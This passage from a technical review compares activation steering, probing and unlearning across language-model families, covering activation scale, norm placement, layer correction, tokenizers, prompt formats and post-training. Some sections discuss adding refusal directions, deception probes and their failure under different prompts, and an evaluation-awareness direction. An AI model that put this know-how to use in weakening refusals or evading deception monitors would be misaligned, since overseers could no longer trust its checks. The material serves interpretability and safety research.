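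Li and colleagues' results suggest that large differences in forgetting mostly disappear when each model has its own settings. But the results cover only three models, and two of them are related because the company Mistral developed both Mixtral and the model Zephyr was built on. Dang and colleagues still found differences between layers in Yi, Llama and Mistral after scaling c to the activations, but they did not retune β and α for each model and layer.

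More recent work has added few families. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compared RMU with a new method, UUE, on Zephyr 7B and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-1.5. In both models, UUE lowered accuracy on WMDP biology and cybersecurity more than RMU did and kept MMLU accuracy slightly higher. The two methods therefore ranked the same in both models, but that could happen even if RMU's settings were poor in both.

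None of these WMDP comparisons includes a Qwen or Gemma model, although those families account for much of the variation in steering and probing. A direct test would run RMU on several families with copied settings, with c scaled to the activations, and with a full search for each model. It would also repeat each run with several random vectors. None of these studies did all of this, so it is unclear how much forgetting a researcher loses by copying settings from one family to another.

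## How do layer norms and activation scale change the effect of a vector?

A steering vector that greatly changes one model's answers can have almost no effect in another model whose activations have larger norms. Unlearning coefficients don't transfer between models for the same reason. Dividing the strength by the typical norm of the residual stream removes this difference in scale, but some models still need a normalized strength several times greater than others.

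### How far a vector turns the residual stream

Suppose that a researcher adds a vector of length 8 at right angles to the residual stream. The stream turns by an angle θ, where

tan θ = 8 / ‖h‖

and ‖h‖ is the stream's original length.

- If ‖h‖ = 10, tan θ is 0.8 and the stream turns by about 39 degrees.
- If ‖h‖ = 600, tan θ is 0.013 and the stream turns by less than 1 degree.

The second model would need a vector of length 480 to turn as far as the first.

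In most current models, the next sublayer responds mainly to how much the added vector changes the residual stream's direction, because RMSNorm discards the stream's length. Ignoring the norm's learned weights, the added vector's contribution to the norm's output is 62% as long as the full output in the first model and 1.3% as long in the second.

The lengths 10 and 600 are invented, but real scales can differ this much. Sadeghi and Becker's variance measurements imply that a single entry of the residual stream typically varies 600 to 800 times more in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Extracted vectors also differ in length between models. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the length of function vectors averaged about 280 in Gemma 2, 16 to 20 in Llama 3.1 and 10 to 13 in Mistral.

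That study also found that Gemma's vectors changed the logit lens readings less than Mistral's did, despite being 15 to 30 times longer. It treats this as evidence against the idea that larger perturbations produce larger changes, and suggests that the effect depends on how well the vector aligns with the output matrix. That may be right, but the raw lengths don't show it, because if Gemma's residual stream is also much longer, its vectors may not have been larger relative to it.

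Two experiments in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) support the focus on direction. In the first, probes worked about as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the original ones, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. The second experiment added a CAA vector and then shrank the residual stream back to its original length. At every strength tested, the models behaved much as they did without the shrinking.

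The angle also depends on where the vector points relative to the stream. If the added vector has r times the stream's length and makes an angle φ with it, then

tan θ = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ)

Adding a vector 0.8 times as long as the residual stream (r = 0.8) turns the stream by 39 degrees when the angle φ between them is 90 degrees, by 26 degrees when φ is 60, and by 49 degrees when φ is 120. When the vector partly points along the stream, part of it only makes the stream longer, which the next RMSNorm undoes.

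### Relative strength

Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

r = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

In the example above, the relative strength is 0.8 in the first model and 0.013 in the second. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of steering across families, uses this measure and notes that researchers usually report raw coefficients. Readers can't tell from a raw coefficient how long the extracted vector is or how long the stream it joins is. The audit therefore scales every direction to length 1 and multiplies it by a chosen fraction of the stream's length. Adaptive RMU applies the same idea to unlearning.

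Researchers can also scale the vector separately for each token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this with the formula

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the direction with length 1 and ‖h‖ is the current token's own length. The experimenters tried α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the same code for every method that adds a vector. Some other methods have no comparable setting. Angular Steering, for example, rotates the activation within a fixed plane, so its strength is already an angle.

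Scaling a vector by token or by layer makes little difference if the activations at a layer have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured these lengths in eight models on 5,918 question-answer pairs. From the fourth layer on, their standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models and 14.6% in any model. Gemma 2 2B was among the more variable, with up to 12.8%. At that spread, a vector with an intended relative strength of 0.8 turns an activation one standard deviation longer than the mean by 35 degrees and one that much shorter by 43. *A Geometric Account* also found more variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. Both papers measured only the last token of each text, whereas steering usually affects many tokens.

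Another sensible way to measure a vector's strength is against the distance between the average activations for a trait and for its opposite. Blas and colleagues used half that distance as their unit. On this scale, the best setting for making Gemma 3 12B more open to experience was 8, which is four times the whole distance. Their scale measures how unnatural a push is for that trait, while relative strength measures how much it disturbs the stream as a whole. A push can therefore have the same relative strength in two models but differ on Blas's scale. If the two averages lie 5% of the stream's length apart in one model and 20% apart in another, the same relative strength is four times as many of Blas's units in the first model.

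### How norm placement affects the stream's length

Model families put their layer norms in different places. In the table, F is an attention or feed-forward sublayer and N is a norm.

| Placement | Stream after the sublayer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before each sublayer | h + F(N(h)) | most Llama and Qwen models, Gemma 1, the first OLMo |
| Before and after | h + N(F(N(h))) | Gemma 2 |
| After only | h + N(F(h)) | OLMo 2 |

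None of these arrangements normalises the stream itself as it passes from layer to layer, so it tends to grow. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, give a simple derivation. If each of L contributions has length 1 and they are independent of each other, the cross terms cancel on average and

E‖h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L‖² = L

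The stream's length is therefore roughly proportional to √L after L contributions. One more contribution at right angles turns the stream by 27 degrees after 4 contributions, when its length is about 2, but by only 7 degrees after 64, when its length is about 8. A steering vector of fixed length likewise turns the stream less in later layers, so raw strengths are not comparable between layers of one model either.

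The stream can grow much faster if later layers produce larger outputs, which maintain those layers' influence as the stream grows. If every layer's output is at right angles to the stream and has 30% of its length, the stream's length grows by a factor of √1.09 per layer, or about 4 over 32 layers. At 50%, it grows about 36-fold. A modest difference in training could therefore leave two models of the same design with very different activation lengths.

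#### Norms before each sublayer

With a norm only before the sublayer, the sublayer's output can have any length. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, discourages later layers from producing the large outputs they would need. The input norm also removes the length of each token's stream from what the layer receives, so a layer can match its output to the average length but not to a particular token's. Franke and colleagues suspect that the norm's learned weights let deep layers produce large outputs anyway. They saw the growth in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in most steering studies.

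#### Norms after each sublayer

A norm after a sublayer sets the length of the sublayer's output through learned weights. If those weights were all 1, each output in Gemma 2 9B would have a length of √3,584, or about 60. The model has 84 sublayers, and if their outputs were all at right angles to each other, the sum would have a length of about 550. The real weights differ from 1, so this only illustrates how a model can end up with a long residual stream.

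The second norm doesn't stop the residual stream from growing. Figliolia and Millidge argue that developers usually exempt the norm's weights from weight decay, so training can enlarge them to give later layers more influence, which makes the stream even longer. In their experiments, the residual stream of standard models grew up to 120 times longer than in a design that keeps length and direction separate. That design also performed better, so a model doesn't need a long stream to work well.

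#### OLMo 2

The turning argument is less exact for OLMo 2, because its sublayers read the stream without normalising it first. The model normalises the queries and keys that determine which earlier tokens attention reads from, but the values attention copies from a token still grow with the length of that token's stream vector. The feed-forward network's non-linear step also responds to this length. A steering vector that makes the stream vector longer could therefore have an effect in OLMo 2 that a norm would remove in Llama.

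Billa's middle-layer steering failed in two models, Gemma 2 2B and a small OLMo 2 model, and both have norms after their sublayers. This placement might change which layers work for steering, but two models are far too few to tell.

### A norm that weakened steering in one Qwen model

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, traced a steering failure to a single norm. They trained their vectors by reinforcement learning instead of extracting them from contrasting examples. With the model frozen, they inserted a vector of zeros at the output of one layer and trained it to make the model solve more maths problems. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

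Most layers of the Qwen model worked well, but layers 23 and 24 did not. The scores below are averages over six maths tests, with the model always choosing its most likely next token.

| Where the vector was added | Average score |
|---|---|
| No vector | 24.8 |
| Layer 22 | 37.1 |
| Layer 23 | 31.4 |
| Layer 24 | 33.4 |
| Layer 25 | 40.8 |

When the model sampled its answers instead, the drop at these two layers was roughly 15 points. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the feed-forward networks of layers 24 and 25. A vector inserted just before layer 25's input norm did poorly, while one inserted just after it did about as well as a vector at layer 25, so the norm was what limited the vector's effect. Llama showed no similar drop at neighbouring layers in the later part of the network.

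A badly chosen strength is an unlikely explanation, since training could make the vector as long as necessary. The residual stream may be so long at this point that even the trained vector barely changed its direction. Alternatively, the norm's learned weights may shrink the entries that the vector relied on. Sinii and colleagues did not test these explanations. The norm does not block every vector's effect, since the effect of a vector at layer 22 must also pass through it. The two layers in between may turn that effect into a form that survives the norm.

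### Models still differ at the same relative strength

If activation scale were the whole explanation, all models should respond at about the same relative strength. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, although they mainly study transferring directions between models. For each of eleven models, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on 128 harmless requests from its average on 128 harmful ones. They then added this direction at every token position of one layer and counted how many of 64 new harmless requests the model refused.

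They measured the vector's strength relative to the median length of the model's activations on ordinary text, and tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The second column gives the lowest strength at which the model refused at least half of the harmless requests. The other columns give the highest share of refusals at any of these strengths, with the vector added a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model.

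| Model | Relative strength needed | Quarter depth | Half depth | Three-quarter depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 56% | 100% | 98% |
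| Gemma 2 27B | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.4 | 58% | 94% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | never reached half | 5% | 20% | 6% |

The strengths in the second column range from 0.1 to 0.8. They are for half depth, except for Qwen2.5 72B, whose strength is for three-quarter depth. Adding a direction at right angles to the stream turns the stream by 6 degrees at strength 0.1 and by 39 degrees at strength 0.8.

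The steps between the tested strengths are large, so small differences in the table may not be real. Llama 3.1 8B could need any strength between 0.4 and 0.8, and Gemma 2 9B any strength between 0.2 and 0.4. But Gemma 2 27B refused half of the requests at 0.1, so Llama 3.1 8B probably needs four to eight times the strength that Gemma 2 27B does. Random vectors of the same length caused almost no refusals on average, which suggests that the refusal direction itself caused the refusals, and that an arbitrary change of the same size would not have.

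A model's family is a poor predictor of the right vector strength. Gemma 2 27B needed at most half the strength that the two smaller Gemma models needed, while the larger Llama models needed more than the smallest one. Norm placement can't explain differences between models in the same family if they all share it, so some other factor must also matter.

Depth matters at least as much. Steering at quarter depth worked perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B but produced no refusals in Qwen2.5 7B at any strength. At three-quarter depth, Qwen2.5 7B looked more responsive than Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 72B responded only at three-quarter depth, and Al Zami and colleagues could read lies in that model only in the last 30% of the layers. Refusal and lying are different concepts, so this model may generally form such directions late. Both large models ran with compressed 4-bit weights, but Llama 3.1 70B responded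 best at half depth, so compression alone is an unlikely cause.

Models could still differ in several ways after the rescaling. The refusal direction may lie at different angles to the residual stream in different models, or capture refusal more cleanly in some than in others. Half depth may be close to the best layer in one model and far from it in another. Only three depths were tested, so some of the variation in strength may come from the choice of layer. Models also differ in how often they refuse without steering. Mistral 7B refused only 9% of harmful requests, so its activations may contain little refusal for the method to find.

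### Layers that partly cancel each other

Results may also vary because of what the next layer does with the added vector. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between cᵢ, the vector that layer i adds to the residual stream, and cᵢ₊₁, the vector that the next layer adds, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text.

In five of the seven families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had a typical similarity of −0.15 to −0.3, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Values around zero would mean that the layers add unrelated information, and values above zero would mean that they reinforce each other. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other in all the families.

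If both contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer removes 20% of what the first one added. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1, but real layer outputs are less random than that. A better baseline is the similarity between neighbouring layers on different tokens, where the second can't be reacting to the first. That similarity averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

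Patrawala and colleagues call this the layer correction mechanism. To check that the second layer reacts to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution up or down before the second layer received it. Cancelling grew roughly in proportion to the contribution, although the effect weakened when they amplified the contribution very strongly.

#### Some directions shrink and others grow

The cancelling is selective. For a small push Δ, the next layer's output changes by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix of the layer's sensitivities, called the Jacobian. Along certain directions, the part of this change that lies along the push itself is λΔ, so what remains of the push in that direction is

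Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

The layer removes the push completely if λ = −1, leaves it unchanged if λ = 0, and increases it by 50% if λ = 0.5. In pairs of layers with correction, the λ values for the main directions of the first layer's output clustered near either −1 or 0.5. In pairs without correction, most values were near 0.

Two equally strong vectors may therefore have different effects. A vector with a relative strength of 0.4 would shrink to almost nothing if the next layer's λ were near −1, and grow to about 0.6 if λ were near 0.5. Whether a particular steering vector shrinks or grows in this way could easily vary between models.

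#### Where the mechanism comes from

The mechanism develops during pretraining, so post-training isn't necessary for it. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of the training steps, visible after 21%, and stronger later. Checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models showed the same pattern.

Layer norms do not seem to cause the mechanism. They could in principle, since a norm hides the stream's length, so a layer might add too much and leave the next one to undo the excess. But that should shrink the whole contribution evenly, and the researchers did not find that. The mechanism is also stronger in Gemma 2, which has an extra norm, than in Gemma 1, and it persists in OLMo 2, which has no norm before its sublayers. GPT-2 and Phi-3 do have norms before their sublayers but lack the mechanism. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have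 prevented it in those families, but they did not test this.

The amount of cancelling also depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about 12 pairs of neighbouring layers showed clear correction on a line break, compared with fewer than 8 on the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, as did the words "user" and "assistant" that mark turns in the chat template. The count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of earlier context. If correction affects steering, a vector might work less well on some tokens and late in a long conversation.

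#### Does it make models harder to steer?

Patrawala and colleagues conjecture that steering may need to overwhelm the correction to have an effect. They ran no steering experiments themselves, but cite as support Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers had to set some features (directions that an automatic method had found in the activations) to as much as ten times their highest natural value.

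A simpler explanation for the factor of ten is that a residual stream contains many features at once, so even the highest natural value of one feature may be a small share of the stream's total length. Multiplying that value by ten might be just enough to change the stream's direction noticeably, with or without any correction.

The strengths that Armstrong and colleagues found don't support the conjecture either. Phi-3-mini belongs to a family without the mechanism, yet it needed a relative strength of 0.4, the same as Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the mechanism is strong. Gemma 2 27B needed the lowest strength of all. This evidence is weak because it covers only one behaviour, the steps in strength were coarse, and the next layer might cancel other directions but not a refusal direction. Still, it suggests that knowing whether a family generally shows correction is not enough to predict how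 hard its models are to steer.

Sinii and colleagues followed the effects of their trained vectors through later layers. In the Qwen model, a vector still shifted activations in very similar directions across tokens one layer later, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. The next layer therefore didn't scramble the vector differently on each token, but it could still have cancelled half of it on every token, because cosine similarity ignores length.

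A more direct test would take fairly little compute. For each model and behaviour, a researcher could estimate how much of the steering vector the next layer cancels by computing v̂ᵀJv̂, where v̂ is the steering direction with length 1 and J is the Jacobian. If the conjecture is right, models with values closer to −1 should need a higher relative strength. Because the Jacobian is only accurate for small pushes, the researcher should also add the vector at full strength and measure how much of it remains after one layer.

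### What a controlled test of norm placement would need

Comparing Gemma 1 with Gemma 2, or OLMo with OLMo 2, does not isolate the effect of norm placement, because the developers also changed other things between versions. A controlled test would train models of the same size on the same data in the same order, with the same tokenizer and post-training, and vary only where the norms go. It would need several training runs per placement, since two runs of the same design may also differ in steerability.

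The researcher would then extract new vectors for several behaviours in each model and test them at every layer, using finely spaced relative strengths. If the models needed different raw strengths but similar relative ones, norm placement would matter mainly through activation length. If the relative strengths or the best layers also differed, norm placement would have to affect how later layers process the vector. Both Franke and colleagues and Figliolia and Millidge have already trained models that differ mainly in how they normalise activations, to study how well the models learn. Steering these models would be a good start, but they are small, and testing refusal would also require safety training.

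## What do the tokenizer and the prompt format change?

Some of the differences that remain at equal relative strength may come from the input text. The tokenizer and the chat template determine which token sits at the position where a researcher reads a direction, so the same code can measure different things in two families. Rewording a prompt can also change a deception probe's score within one model about as much as switching families does. No published experiment appears to have tested steering or probing on models that differ only in their tokenizers, so we don't know how much of the variation comes from the tokenizer itself.

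### Which token the recipe reads

Most recipes read the residual stream at only one token, usually the last. Code that counts back a fixed number of tokens from the end can select different tokens in different model families.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, looked for a direction that represents a model's awareness of being tested. They asked models whether they knew they were taking a benchmark test, offered "(A)" and "(B)" as answers, and wanted the activation at the closing parenthesis. When they read from a fixed position, they often got an end-of-sequence token instead, or a padding token that only fills out a short text. The parenthesis was the third token from the end in Gemma 3 and Llama 3 but the second from the end in Phi-3.

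| Position from the end | Gemma 3 and Llama 3 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | a token after the answer | closing parenthesis |
| Third | closing parenthesis | probably the answer letter |

Code that always reads the third token would average activations at the parenthesis in Gemma and at the letter in Phi-3. If "A" were the positive answer more often than "B", the Phi-3 vector would partly encode the letter. The letter's position was the same within each family, across three Gemma 3 models and two Phi-3 models, so the effect of this mistake could easily be misread as a difference between families. Singh and Chaudhary corrected the positions but did not report how well the uncorrected vectors worked, so the size of the error is unknown.

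Tokenizers also differ in how they treat numbers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists how 14 common tokenizers handle them. Llama 3.2's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so "42" can be a single token. The tokenizers of Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 split numbers into single digits, so "42" becomes "4" and "2".

Suppose a researcher wants a direction that separates numbers in the forties from numbers in the seventies, and reads the activations at the last token of each number.

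| | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of 41, 42, 43 | 41, 42, 43 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Last tokens of 71, 72, 73 | 71, 72, 73 | 1, 2, 3 |

Let e(x) be the vector that the look-up table gives for token x. Before the first layer, the difference of means in Qwen is

⅓[e(1) + e(2) + e(3)] − ⅓[e(1) + e(2) + e(3)] = 0

In Llama, the two groups have different tokens, so the difference is not zero. Qwen's vector can distinguish the groups only after attention has moved information from the first digit to the second. The best layer for steering could therefore come later in Qwen even if both models represented numbers in the same way. Reading the activations at the first digit instead would separate the groups immediately, but those activations are the same whether "4" begins 42 or 4,000.

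Token position can also change which concept the direction represents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. One separates harmful from harmless requests at the instruction, and the other represents refusal at a later token, where the model's response is determined. Their cosine similarity was only 0.16. A researcher who looks for a refusal direction at too early a token may therefore find a harmfulness direction instead.

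The last token is usually a sensible choice for probes. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with two ways of combining scores from all tokens. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Averaging over tokens lowered the scores for truthfulness but not for sentiment, perhaps because a review expresses sentiment throughout.

### Tokenizer problems in cross-family studies

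Billa had to correct the Linear Accessibility Profile code for Mistral, whose tokenizer encodes a digit as a space marker followed by the digit. The code originally took the first token as the correct answer, so it would have checked for a space marker after "2 + 5 =" instead of a 7. After Billa changed the code to take the last token, Mistral answered 64.5% of the arithmetic prompts correctly and showed much the same pattern across layers as the other models.

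A tokenizer can change which concepts a study covers, as well as the score for each concept. Billa left two of the 25 concept sets out of the tests on Pythia because its tokenizer splits "mammal" and "inedible" into several tokens. For multi-token answers, Billa suggests using the first token instead, such as "Par" for "Paris". This works less well for numbers, because a tokenizer that splits them into digits starts 4, 42 and 417 with the same token.

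Da Silva and colleagues couldn't test task vectors on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2 because tokenization and caching changed between versions of the Hugging Face software library they used. Both families apply normalization after their sublayers, so the task-vector results provide no evidence about whether that placement matters.

Da Silva and colleagues also found no pattern between vocabulary size and steering failures. The tokenizer could still have an effect, because vocabulary size doesn't reliably predict how a tokenizer splits text. Llama 3.2's tokenizer has about 128,000 entries and Mistral's newer one, Tekken, has about 130,000, but of the two, only Tekken splits numbers into single digits. Phi-3's and Gemma 2's tokenizers both split numbers this way, although Gemma's vocabulary is eight times larger.

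### Changing the prompt in a fixed model

The prompt is easier to study than the tokenizer, because a researcher can change it without training a new model. The results so far suggest that prompt format can change activations a lot without changing how well steering works.

Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types on Llama 2 7B Chat, varying the reading position along with the prompt. Some prompts already contained the answer letter, and the researchers read the activation there. Others used instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour and stopped before the answer, so the researchers read the activation at the last token of the question. The resulting vectors pointed in very different directions. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine similarity above 0.99 when the researchers used at least 200 examples.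 Vectors from different prompt types still steered about equally well, which is evidence against prompt format as a major cause of differences in steerability, but the comparison covers only one model and two-choice questions.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) found that steering remained about as effective when the instructions were reworded, although the best steering strength shifted somewhat. The researchers computed vectors with one wording and tested them with others, including paraphrases by GPT-4.5. They ran this test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which they chose because steering had worked best on it, so steering may be less robust to rewording in other models.

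Removing the chat template has a large effect on activations. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models talk about themselves, compared eight instruction-tuned models, with and without their templates, to the corresponding base models. Without the template, an instruction-tuned model's activations were on average 38% of the way along the line from the base model's activations to its own activations with the template. The template accounted for the other 62% of the shift along that line, with no change to the weights. Questions about the model itself may be an extreme case, because the template prompts the model to answer as an assistant.

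Choosing a template for a comparison between families is hard. Sinii and colleagues used a template with special chat tokens for their Qwen models but a plain-text one for Llama 3.1 8B, because that model had no pretrained chat tokens. Their Qwen and Llama results therefore differ in template as well as in family. Giving every model the same plain text would remove the template difference, but chat models might then behave unusually.

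Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a better approach with two Llama models, a Mistral and a Qwen. Raj kept each model's own template and matched positions by their role in the conversation, scoring where the model was about to choose its answer and steering from where it started to write. This prevents the mix-up between letters and parentheses, but any effect of the template itself still counts as a difference between models.

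### System prompts and 2,000 deception probes

The choice of prompt seems to matter much more for deception probes than for the steering vectors above. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements after two system prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other to be deceptive. They trained each probe to identify which prompt came before a statement from the activations on that statement. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true.

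One study trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt pair, training statements, layer and tokens, and tested them on examples from three deception datasets. It then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
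| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. They wrote 57 new prompt pairs with Claude's help, including seven control pairs that were not about deception. If the analysis included the control pairs, they would have raised the prompt's share. The researchers tried only three layers in Gemma, all between about half and three quarters of the way through the model. If a wider range of layers had raised the layer's contribution from 2.7 to 30 units and left everything else unchanged, the prompt's share would have fallen from 70.6% to 55% (70.6 / 127.3), which would still be the largest.

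Position may still matter in other cases, despite the tiny share for tokens here. The system prompt comes before the whole statement, so every token of the statement can carry traces of it. But whether an answer is true may only become clear at its end, which would explain why Sadeghi and Becker got better results from the last token.

The prompt had a large effect on some datasets. On a dataset that tests whether pressure makes models contradict what they know, the default prompt pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a pair about being dishonest under pressure gave 0.697. This gap of 0.32 is slightly larger than the gap of 0.29 between model families for the middle-layer probe in *The Geometry of Lies*. Most gains were smaller. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 with the default pair, 0.721 with the best single pair, and 0.797 with the best pair for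 each dataset. The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose those pairs by their test results.

#### Why this matters for comparisons between families

Model families handle system prompts differently. Gemma 2 has no system message, so researchers have to put instructions somewhere else, usually at the start of the user's message. Qwen2.5 inserts a default system message if the researcher doesn't supply one, so an instruction in the user's message would follow text the researcher didn't write. The same instruction to deceive could therefore affect one model's activations much more strongly than another's.

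The similar shares for Gemma and Llama show that the choice of prompt matters about equally in both, even though only one has a system message. They don't show whether the same prompts work best in both, which matters when comparing families. If Llama's best prompt pair worked poorly for Qwen, using it for both would make Qwen look harder to probe. This could partly explain why a similar probe did no better than guessing in Qwen2.5 72B in *The Geometry of Lies*. Testing every family with the same set of prompt pairs would show whether the ranking of families depends on the pair.

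### How to measure the tokenizer's share

The models for such an experiment already exist. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about 1 billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data mix and number of training tokens. If two models' vocabularies shared a token, its vector started with the same value in both. The tokenizers include those of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.

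The study tested how well the models cope with typos, unusual spellings and formatting, but did not test steering or probing. On average, such changes reduced accuracy by 26% in the models with Llama, Qwen and Gemma tokenizers. Some effects differed between tokenizers, with mathematical formatting reducing accuracy by 17% for Llama's and 26% for Qwen's. The tests measured only the models' answers, so the effect on internal directions could be larger or smaller.

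A researcher could measure that effect as follows:

1. Choose tasks that small base models can do, such as forming past tenses or recognising sentiment, and compute new probes and steering vectors in each model.
2. Read each direction at a fixed position from the end, at the last token of the relevant word, and as an average over all the word's tokens.
3. Steer at every layer with the same set of relative strengths.
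4. Repeat the tests using only words that are single tokens in every vocabulary, leaving out the one model that reads raw bytes.

If the models differed at a fixed position but not at the last token of the word, the reading position would explain the difference. If they differed on words split into several tokens but not on single-token words, the splitting would be the likely cause. Differences that remained on single-token words would suggest that training with another tokenizer had changed the model's representations more broadly.

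Like a test of norm placement, the experiment would need several training runs per tokenizer. The variance due to the tokenizer is then approximately

V = Var(mₜ) − s²/S

where mₜ is the average steerability of the models with tokenizer t, s² is the variance between runs with the same tokenizer, and S is the number of runs per tokenizer. Dividing V by the corresponding variance between released families of similar size would give a rough estimate of the tokenizer's share.

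The existing models complicate this in two ways. First, every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so those with longer tokens were trained on more text. The model with Gemma 2's tokenizer was trained on 471 gigabytes, and the byte-level model on 100. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, which could serve as a check. Second, the tokenizers differ in several ways at once, so the result would not show whether digit splitting, vocabulary size or something else was responsible.

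All 14 are base models, so testing refusal would require giving each one the same post-training. Testing the template's effect would require a separate experiment that trains copies of one base model on the same conversations with different templates and compares how well each copy can be steered.

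## Does safety training change how well a model can be steered?

Post-training changes how a model responds to steering, but there is little evidence that safety training in particular makes models harder to steer. The clearest changes occur during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning have raised steerability in some experiments and lowered it in others.

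The best evidence comes from checkpoints of a single model. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints of its OLMo models from after pretraining, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. These checkpoints share an architecture, a tokenizer and a pretraining run, so norm placement or digit splitting cannot explain a difference between them.

A base model has no chat template, so researchers who compare it with a tuned model may end up changing the prompt along with the weights. In *Represented but misread* (2026), SFT at first seemed to reverse how a model used one of its internal directions, but the reversal disappeared when both checkpoints got the same plain prompt. Each training stage also uses different data and starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so a change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints could come from the DPO objective, the preference data or simply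 more training.

### Honesty steering in OLMo 3

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tested honesty steering on seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The method trains a small adapter that rotates and rescales parts of the model's weight matrices, rather than adding a fixed vector. Training uses 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest. It pushes activations in opposite directions at the adapter's +1 and −1 settings and penalises incoherent text.

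The test consists of 1,360 moral dilemmas with yes/no answers, some of which set honesty against values such as loyalty. Clark counts how many answers switch between yes and no under steering:

n = max(0, correct switches − wrong switches)

P = n / (n + a)

R = n / N

score = 100 · 2PR / (P + R)

N is the number of honesty questions, and a is the number of answers that switch on control questions, such as sums or the model's favourite colour, which honesty steering should not affect. Suppose 12 of 100 honesty answers switch in the intended direction, 2 switch in the wrong direction, and 10 control answers switch. Then n is 10, P is 0.5, R is 0.1 and the score is 16.7. Clark's full version also gives more weight to switches of confident answers and penalises weak effects.

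OLMo 3 has two branches of post-training. The Instruct branch uses chat data and explicit safety data, and its reinforcement learning rewards answers that people prefer and refusals of harmful requests. The Think branch uses worked reasoning in maths, code and science, and its reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

| Checkpoint | Instruct: score | Instruct: honesty answers switched | Think: score | Think: honesty answers switched |
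|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1.8 | 5.3% | 4.2 | 9.6% |
| After DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 | 3.6% |
| Final | 0.3 | 2.5% | 6.4 | 14.5% |

The base model scored 0.0, perhaps because it does not follow instructions well enough for the test to work.

Clark hypothesizes that post-training narrows a model's internal representations. On this view, safety training also adds filters near the output that block attempts to change the model's persona, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure more flexible.

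The scores fit this explanation only loosely. DPO lowered the score by about 70% on both branches, so that drop is not specific to the safety-trained one. The branches differ most at the final stage, and nearly all of that difference comes from the rise on the Think branch, since the Instruct score could fall by at most 0.6. The Think branch also had some safety training, because its data include safety examples in a reasoning format.

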